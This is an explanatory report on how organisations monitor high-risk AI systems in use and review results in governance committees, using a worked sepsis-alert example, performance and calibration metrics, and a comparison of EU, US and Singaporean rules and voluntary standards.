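# Monitoring high-risk AI systems in use and reviewing the results in governance committees

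## High-risk systems, and how monitoring leads to review

Monitoring an AI system means repeatedly measuring how it behaves in real use and what happens to the people it affects. A hospital might monitor software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a bank might monitor a credit model, and an employer might monitor a tool that ranks job applicants. In a review, someone with authority reads the measurements and decides whether to continue, change or stop using the system. The more important decisions go to a governance committee, a standing group that oversees AI systems across the organisation.

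A system is high-risk when its mistakes can seriously damage somebody's health, safety, rights or livelihood. This depends far more on how the system is used than on its technology. A language model that is low-risk when it tidies up meeting notes becomes high-risk when it ranks job applicants. Simple systems can be high-risk too. The first Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted, was a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula. Autonomy also matters, and Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, advises more extensive monitoring of highly autonomous systems. Legal definitions of "high-risk" differ from this one and from each other.

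### A sepsis alert in numbers

In this invented example, a hospital uses software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results. It alerts a nurse when a patient's risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, passes a set level. In a month the software scores 10,000 admissions, and 500 of those patients develop sepsis. It raises 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are correct. Each admission counts once, however many times the software scores it.

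If 300 of 1,000 alerts are correct, the other 700 are false alarms. If 300 of the 500 sepsis patients had an alert, the other 200 did not. The remaining 8,800 patients had neither sepsis nor an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who had an alert, is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who had no alert, is 8,800 ÷ 9,500, or 92.6%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. Nurses on the ward mostly experience the positive predictive value, since seven in ten alerts are false alarms. The software classifies 91% of all admissions correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 95% correctly.

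Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. If the number of cases halves to 250 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software raises 150 correct alerts and about 718 false ones. The positive predictive value drops to 17%, even though the model has not become worse.

The invented alert performs slightly better than a real one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that used the second version of Epic's model. With the alert threshold set at each site to give 60% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get an alert that performed very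 differently. Positive predictive value also depends on whether it is counted by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the same model at another institution and found a value of 14.5% by patient and 4% by prediction.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

Developers mostly test a system under conditions they control. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. A test would also go out of date over time, even if it had no flaws.

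The population can change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the days three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the rise may partly have occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and kept the sicker patients.

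Inputs also change for ordinary reasons, such as a laboratory ordering fewer tests of one kind, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes hospitals where changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests shifted the data going into a clinical model. An upgrade of the troponin test did not shift the data.

The way people use an AI tool also changes as they gain experience. They alter their prompts and expect different things of it, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends continuing monitoring to detect this drift. With the sepsis alert, a nurse who has just answered seven false alarms may respond more slowly to the eighth.

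Unlike the invented hospital, an organisation that rents a language model over the internet may not know which model it is running. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update the model, its safety policies and the servers behind an unchanged address. It cites a case from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025, and that the company at first had trouble telling users' reports from the normal variation in feedback. A deployer can therefore hold honest compliance documents about a model that the provider no longer serves, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that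 nothing in an old audit result shows that it has expired.

The least obvious source of change is the system itself. Suppose treatment after an alert now prevents sepsis in 100 of the 300 patients whom the software correctly flagged. The hospital will count 400 sepsis cases, 200 correct alerts and 800 false ones. Sensitivity will appear to fall from 60% to 50% and positive predictive value from 30% to 20%, only because treatment prevented those 100 cases. A hospital that didn't account for this effect might scrap a model that was saving lives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success. In the simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the effect understated sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, in relative terms, once the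 model had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

The distortion can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The standard research definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to meet the definition, so the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, but sepsis rates at their four sites stayed at historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely.

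### Four things to monitor

Performance, accuracy, safety and controls need separate measurements, because any one of them can fail while the other three look healthy.

Performance is whether the system does the job the hospital installed it for, which means that it runs, its output reaches people in time, and it improves their work. Suppose the sepsis software scores every patient correctly, but an overloaded server delivers each message four hours late. The two-by-two table stays the same, and nurses answer every message. No patient comes to harm, because doctors have already spotted the sick ones, but the alert is useless. Something similar happened in two county emergency departments in 2023, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert gave doctors a median warning of zero minutes. Accuracy was also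 poor there, with a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window, so timing was not the only problem.

Accuracy is agreement between the outputs and the outcome labels, which record who was later found to have developed sepsis. Suppose the laboratory changes supplier and the software misreads one type of blood test. Sensitivity falls to 40%, and 300 patients a month now develop sepsis without an alert, up from 200. The software still runs, messages arrive on time and staff respond to them. The incident log stays empty because ward doctors identify the extra 100 patients themselves, though they may not manage to do so next month.

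Safety means that people do not come to harm through the system, and good predictions do not guarantee it. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to spare dying patients burdensome radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited. Although staff follow the protocol exactly, these patients die earlier than they would have with treatment, and the model now separates long from short survivors better than it did before.

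A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. In the invented hospital, one control sends any alert that nobody answers within 15 minutes to the senior nurse. A software update switches that rule off. Nurses answer every alert that month, so the fault does not show up in any other figure. Unless somebody tests the rule, the hospital will not discover the fault until the first busy night. The human response to an alert is also a control. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

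Monitoring terms vary between sources. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in use at Stanford Health Care, which sorts monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Its "performance" category mostly covers accuracy in the sense above, while uptime falls under integrity and benefit to patients under impact. A committee that receives a report headed "performance" should check which meaning the writer intended.

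### Who does what

The provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Epic is a provider, and a hospital running its sepsis model is a deployer. Neither has all the information, since the provider knows when the model changed and the hospital knows what happened to the patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* accordingly has developers track drift and stability and adopting organisations monitor the safety of clinical work. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends stating this division explicitly in procurement and governance arrangements. This is sensible because each side can easily assume that the other is monitoring the system.

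Within the deployer, each system has an accountable owner, a named person who answers for it and has the authority to restrict or stop it. For the sepsis alert, this might be the head of emergency medicine. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations share responsibility for a model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. They can share the work, but one of them still has to be able to switch the alert off at any hour without convening the other two.

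The validator tests the model before launch and again after important changes, and should not be the person who built it. The auditor examines the organisation, checking whether the monthly figures exist, whether the owner acted on them, and whether the validator was independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for an outside assessor to ask leaders, including who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down. A leader who cannot say what would cause a shutdown has probably never set a threshold for one. The governance committee reads the validator's and auditor's findings and decides whether to approve, restrict or withdraw the system.

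### Once round the loop

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Governance adds two steps, reporting to the committee and revising the plan. All eight occur during one bad month at the fictional hospital.

The hospital wrote its monitoring plan before launch. Like the plans Keyes and colleagues describe, it specifies the metric, the time of review, the person responsible and the follow-up action. The sepsis plan makes the head of emergency medicine responsible for reviewing sensitivity each month and investigating if it is below 50%. The 50% is a threshold, a value fixed in advance that triggers a stated action when crossed. This month 500 patients again developed sepsis, but only 225 of them had an alert.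 Sensitivity is therefore 45%, so the head of emergency medicine gets an automatic message the same day.

The process can easily break down after a problem is detected. Naveed and colleagues found that software already handles most detection and alerting, while investigation still depends heavily on people. In the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report, one participant complained that the plan was unclear once somebody had detected an anomaly.

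An engineer cannot tell from a statistical alert alone why a number has fallen below a threshold. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose younger users suddenly seem to visit less, which sets off an alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, no action is needed. If the cause is a competitor's flash sale, the model needs retraining, and if it is a corrupted data feed, the feed needs repair.

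At the hospital, the data scientist discovers that the laboratory renamed its lactate test and that the software has treated the result as missing since then. The owner orders extra nurse screening on the wards while the IT department repairs the feed. The team then rescores the month's admissions with the correct values, and sensitivity returns to 60%. The repair counts as a corrective action because its owner, deadline and final check are on record. Retraining the model on a month of missing lactate results would have made matters worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) treats retraining as an option after the cause has been investigated, not an automatic response.

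The owner tells the committee about the 45% figure, its cause, and what happened to each of the 75 patients who would otherwise have had an alert. The committee lets the alert continue but asks why a renamed test went unnoticed for most of a month. The delay occurred because sensitivity depends on outcome labels, which arrive late. A daily count of missing laboratory values would have exposed the fault by the next morning, so the hospital adds that count to the plan.

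## What laws and regulators require

The fictional hospital chose its own 50% threshold, its monthly review and the committee that heard about the renamed lactate test, and the law would have left most of those choices to the hospital. As of December 2026, the EU, US federal and Singaporean rules on high-risk AI require or advise organisations to keep monitoring their systems, but largely let each organisation decide how often. The exact numbers in the rules mostly concern other matters, such as how soon a company must report a death and when each rule begins to apply.

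The rules also differ in how binding they are. Companies that breach the EU's AI Act can be fined millions of euros, while American bank regulators have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance on models.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Many medical devices meet this test, and sepsis software usually would. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, border control and policing. Unless a listed system profiles people, its provider can take it out of the high-risk category by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

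These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change gave employers and lenders 16 more months, as Tech Jack Solutions noted while the deal was still provisional.

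Anyone reading the Act online should check the version. *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, has shown the incident-reporting article with its old start date. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, on a European Commission website, uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and labels the amended passages. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes throughout the Act.

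Article 111 gives older systems further leeway. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore install a credit model in November 2027, never redesign it, and use it for years without having to meet these duties. This is odd because a model that nobody updates is especially likely to become less accurate as its applicants change.

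Article 72 of the EU AI Act gives the provider the main monitoring duty. The provider must write a post-market monitoring plan and keep it in the system's technical documentation. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

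Deployers hold much of the necessary data, such as which patients developed sepsis. Article 72 mentions deployers as a possible source of data but does not list what they must hand over, so providers and deployers have to settle that in their contract.

The 2026 amendment also weakened the rules on what a plan must contain. Originally the Commission had until February 2026 to adopt a binding implementing act with a template and a list of required elements. It now has until 2 September 2027 to adopt non-binding guidance with a template. If the Commission meets that deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have the template three months before their duties begin. Manufacturers that already monitor their products under certain other EU laws, including those on medical devices, may add the AI elements to their existing plans if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the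 same option for credit and insurance systems.

Article 72 does not set a review interval or require a governance committee. Article 9 comes closest, since it requires regular and systematic review of the provider's risk management process throughout the system's life.

**What the deployer must do.** Under Article 26, the deployer has a smaller role than the provider. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The hospital therefore needs someone who can switch the alert off, and an accountable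 owner has that power. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

The weak point is the reliance on the provider's instructions. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different sites. If a provider does not tell hospitals to check accuracy on their own patients, a hospital could follow the instructions and never find out that its threshold was wrong.

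**Reporting serious incidents.** The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting, 2025). The word "indirectly" matters for software that only advises people, because any harm comes through the decision of someone such as a doctor or loan officer. The definition excludes near misses.

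Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for products on sale. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

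If an employer discovers on 1 March 2028 that its screening tool has been rejecting applicants because of a disability, in breach of EU equality law, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider must report by 16 March at the latest, 15 days after the discovery. If the provider does not answer the employer within 24 hours, the employer takes over its reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the regime. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and it must also inform the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and retraining the model could break this rule.

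Medical devices have a separate reporting process. If sepsis software contributes to a death, the manufacturer reports it under the EU's medical-device rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

The Act is binding, and a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face lower caps.

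### US banks

Bank regulators wrote rules for models long before most other regulators took an interest in AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that became the standard reference on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2.

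The 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. It made the board of directors ultimately responsible for the framework. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's model risk policies and review them annually, and senior management was to report regularly to the board on significant model risk.

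SR 26-2 drops the annual review and assigns no duties to directors. The frequency and scope of a bank's monitoring reports now depend on the model's nature and materiality, and on whether new data or methods are available. Under the guidance, banks should still define roles clearly, and internal audit should still evaluate whether risk management works.

Some banks may have thought the old guidance required more than it did. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the new guidance, cites a 2025 clarification that the old guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A yearly check on whether validation is still sufficient takes much less work than a new validation.

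A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance and whether it is becoming material. Model risk means possible "adverse financial consequences", so a credit model for a small loan programme could be immaterial to the bank even if its output determines whether thousands of people can borrow. In the EU, the same model would generally be high-risk, however small the portfolio. In the US, lenders' duties to those applicants come from fair-lending law.

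The 2026 revision kept the valuable idea of effective challenge, which it defines as critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to bring about change. The last condition is easy to neglect, but a skilled validator does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to respond to their reports.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For those systems, a footnote says only that a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. The guidance gives no advice, for example, on how to monitor an AI agent that negotiates repayment plans with customers in arrears. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including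 generative AI and agents.

Neither the old nor the new text is law, but SR 26-2 states outright that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC has also rescinded the model-risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. In effect, regulators have given up most of their say over monitoring itself, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

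### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have stricter instructions than banks. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (M-25-21), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists many uses that are presumed to qualify, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, crime prediction, decisions on federal benefits, and the hiring of federal staff. The list would include a sepsis alert in a veterans' hospital, but the memo does not apply to private hospitals.

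An agency can overturn the presumption that a use is high-impact in writing. For example, it could argue that a nurse's judgement, not the AI alert, is the principal basis for treatment. Under the memo, human oversight of a decision doesn't stop a use from being high-impact, but AI that merely contributes to a decision may still fall outside the definition.

Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, comments from a reviewer who was not involved in development, and the signature of the person accepting the risk.

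After deployment, the agency must carry out testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to identify harm to performance, security or people's rights. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its context or data. The memo does not define "periodic", but its predecessor, M-24-10 of March 2024, required human review at least once a year and after significant modifications. Within about a year, the US government removed annual minimums from both its instructions to agencies and its guidance to banks.

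The larger agencies must also have an AI Governance Board. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, the agency's Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and its members represent IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, and civil rights and liberties. An existing body can serve as the board. The board coordinates and governs the agency's use of AI, but the memo does not require it to review monitoring results. The Chief AI Officer sets up the process for measuring how high-impact systems perform, and each agency decides how many of the results reach the board.

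The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses, and it requires them to safely discontinue any use that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The memo sets no annual check for the AI systems themselves. Agencies must follow the memo, but it creates no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by a badly monitored system would have to base a lawsuit on another law.

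### Singapore's financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* specifies that these technologies include generative AI and agents, which the American guidance leaves out. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

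The board and senior management must oversee AI risk, with clear accountability and a stated risk appetite. Institutions should identify, assess and manage risks throughout an AI system's life, including risks from third-party AI. They can decide how to do this based on the nature and scale of their AI use.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capability. The draft listed monitoring among the life cycle controls. If the final text does too, institutions will have to meet the expectations on board oversight a year before those on monitoring.

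The draft MAS published in November 2025 proposed an up-to-date inventory of all AI use and an assessment of each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. An institution whose overall AI risk was material would have had to set up a dedicated committee drawn from several functions. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the draft also included independent reviews before deployment, and robust monitoring and periodic reviews of aggregate risk afterwards. Aggregate risk is easy to miss when a committee examines systems one at a time, because ten acceptable models may all depend on the same data supplier. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but still likely to mean major compliance work.

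MAS does not fine institutions for breaching its guidelines, but under its general policy, how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of that institution's risk. This makes the guidelines harder to ignore than SR 26-2, although neither is law.

### Voluntary standards

Organisations outside these regimes often turn to a published standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023. One of its recommended outcomes, Govern 1.5, is that the organisation has planned ongoing monitoring and periodic review, defined who does what, and determined how often the review takes place. The framework doesn't set the interval, so a review every five years would satisfy this wording as well as a monthly one. The outcome is still useful because somebody has to write the interval down, where a committee or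 an auditor can question it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when to measure it, and when to evaluate the results. It also requires internal audits and a review by top management, both at "planned intervals". The managers must consider trends in monitoring results, audit findings, problems and corrective actions, and what happened to the decisions from their last review. These topics are a reasonable starting agenda for a governance committee.

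The standard is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor, who normally returns every year. The certificate covers the management system, not individual models, so a hospital could hold one while its sepsis alert was missing more than half the cases.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who monitors | Who reviews | How often | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
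| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Provider; no committee required | Throughout the system's life; no set interval | Yes, from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Competent people with authority to oversee the system | No set interval | Yes, from the same dates |
| SR 26-2, US banks | Bank | Objective experts; internal audit evaluates the process | Depends on the model and its materiality | No |
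| M-25-21, US agencies | Federal agency | Human reviewers; a board coordinates AI use | "Periodic"; waivers every year | Yes, but only on agencies |
| MAS guidelines, Singapore | Financial institution | Board and senior management oversee | In proportion to risk | No, but MAS can take observance into account |
| NIST framework, Govern 1.5 | Any organisation | People the organisation names | The organisation decides | No |
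| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9 | Any organisation | Internal auditors and top management | "Planned intervals" | Only for certification or under a contract |

### Flexibility or enforceable minimums

The main dispute is over how much of this a regulator should fix in advance. When MAS consulted on its draft, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, argued in detail for flexibility. It said that risk comes from how a firm uses AI and how much it relies on it. A simple model that affects clients can be high-risk, and a complicated internal tool can be harmless, so ASIFMA opposed using complexity as a main measure of risk. It was right, since Epic's first sepsis model was both simple and high-risk.

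ASIFMA also opposed a compulsory new AI committee, because most institutions already have risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the work. It warned that requiring a full inventory entry for every use of AI would be a heavy burden and discourage firms from adopting more. It added that technical rules can become outdated or prove impractical. For example, some systems cannot have a simple kill switch and might need a limit on their activity or a fallback instead. Both US documents take a similar approach in some respects. SR 26-2 accepts that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another, and M-25-21 lets agencies use existing bodies as their governance boards.

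Some of ASIFMA's other requests would weaken monitoring. It asked MAS to confirm that independent parties could base their assessments on operational performance results, and that periodic revalidation might not be necessary. Operational results can look good while accuracy falls, and a reviewer who saw only those results would have no reason to challenge the system.

The association's response also shows how hard purely flexible rules are to work with. It asked MAS for examples of monitoring metrics, self-assessment checklists and templates, and a definition of "inadequate" disclosure by a vendor, but cautioned that defining material dependence on AI could undermine firms' own judgement. It also reported that vendors often change their AI products without notice, a problem that no bank's review schedule can fully solve. A firm duty on vendors to announce changes would help more, but ASIFMA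 wanted MAS to confine notification to general-purpose AI providers with which a firm contracts directly.

Civil-liberties groups have argued for keeping and enforcing minimum duties. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) urged the EU to reject calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act and to enforce the incident-reporting rules in Article 73. The EU went ahead with a delay. The group's worry about delay is understandable, because people rejected by a hiring or credit system usually cannot see how often anyone checks it. If a rule requires only "periodic" checks, an organisation that rarely checks can claim to comply.

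A fixed interval does not guarantee good monitoring either. With only an annual review, the fictional hospital could have lost 900 correct alerts instead of 75 because of the renamed lactate test, and it would still have met an annual minimum. Such a minimum mainly affects organisations that would otherwise never check their systems. Since July 2023, for example, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

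Fixed rules are easier to justify for incident reports than for routine reviews. A regulator cannot know in advance whether a model needs checking every day or every quarter, because that depends on how fast its data change and how soon outcomes are known. That uncertainty no longer matters once somebody has died, and a 10-day deadline for reporting the death is as workable for a small clinic's supplier as for a large bank's. The AI Act already makes this distinction, requiring a proportionate monitoring plan in Article 72 and setting fixed reporting deadlines in Article 73. It lacks a rule requiring the provider or deployer to state its chosen review interval and defend it to someone independent.

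## Measuring performance and accuracy in use

The rules on monitoring leave the choice of metrics largely to the organisation. Each common metric measures only one aspect of performance, so the metric a hospital tracks can stay steady for months while its alert gets worse.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 metrics for models that predict whether an outcome will occur. For most purposes it recommends the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. A monitoring team also needs to know whether the model's scores reach staff and whether patients' outcomes improve.

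| Question | Metric | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients who develop sepsis get higher scores than the rest? | AUROC | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| How many cases does the alert miss, and how many alerts are false? | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value | Whether another threshold would work better |
| Does a predicted risk of 20% mean 20%? | Calibration intercept and slope | Whether the model tells patients apart |
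| Do correct alerts outweigh false ones? | Net benefit | Whether staff act on the alerts |
| Do patients do better? | Deaths or time to treatment, against a comparison group | Why the result changed |
| Does every patient get a score in time? | Uptime, delay, missing inputs | Whether the scores are right |

### Ranking, errors and calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks people by risk. For a sepsis model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some researchers think the AUROC is misleading for rare outcomes and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because that area changes with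 how common the outcome is. They add that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful, because it doesn't account for the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value describe the errors at the threshold in use, and moving the threshold changes all three. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows clinicians the likely results of several thresholds before they choose one. In the paper's hypothetical example of 930 patients over ten months, a threshold of 0.586 gives about 7 alerts a month. More than half are correct, but they find only 39 of the 205 cases. A threshold of 0.192 gives about 49 alerts a month and finds 154 cases, but fewer than a third of the alerts are correct. If every alert requires a scarce specialist,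 the higher threshold may be the only workable one.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. It ranked the women well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

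Two further numbers come from a regression of the outcome on the prediction:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

To check calibration, the analyst fits the equation log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to an actual 25%. To find the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a again. The intercept is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average. With an intercept of −0.27, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 8%.

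The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration:

Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common the event is. In a hypothetical hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, a useless formula that gave everyone a 5% risk would score 0.0475, which looks excellent. Analysts therefore often report 1 − (the model's score ÷ the formula's score), which is 0 for a model that scores the same as the formula and 1 for a perfect model.

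None of these numbers includes the cost of errors. Net benefit does:

net benefit = correct alerts ÷ N − (false alerts ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Suppose the hospital would accept nine false alarms to catch one case. Then t is 10%, each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a correct alert, and the month's 300 correct and 700 false alerts are worth as much as 300 − 78 = 222 correct alerts with no false ones. If the nurses are so stretched that a false alarm does three-sevenths as much harm as a correct alert does good, the net benefit is zero. A hospital can't calculate net benefit without deciding how many false alarms it would accept to catch one case, and that decision is as much for clinicians and managers as for data scientists.

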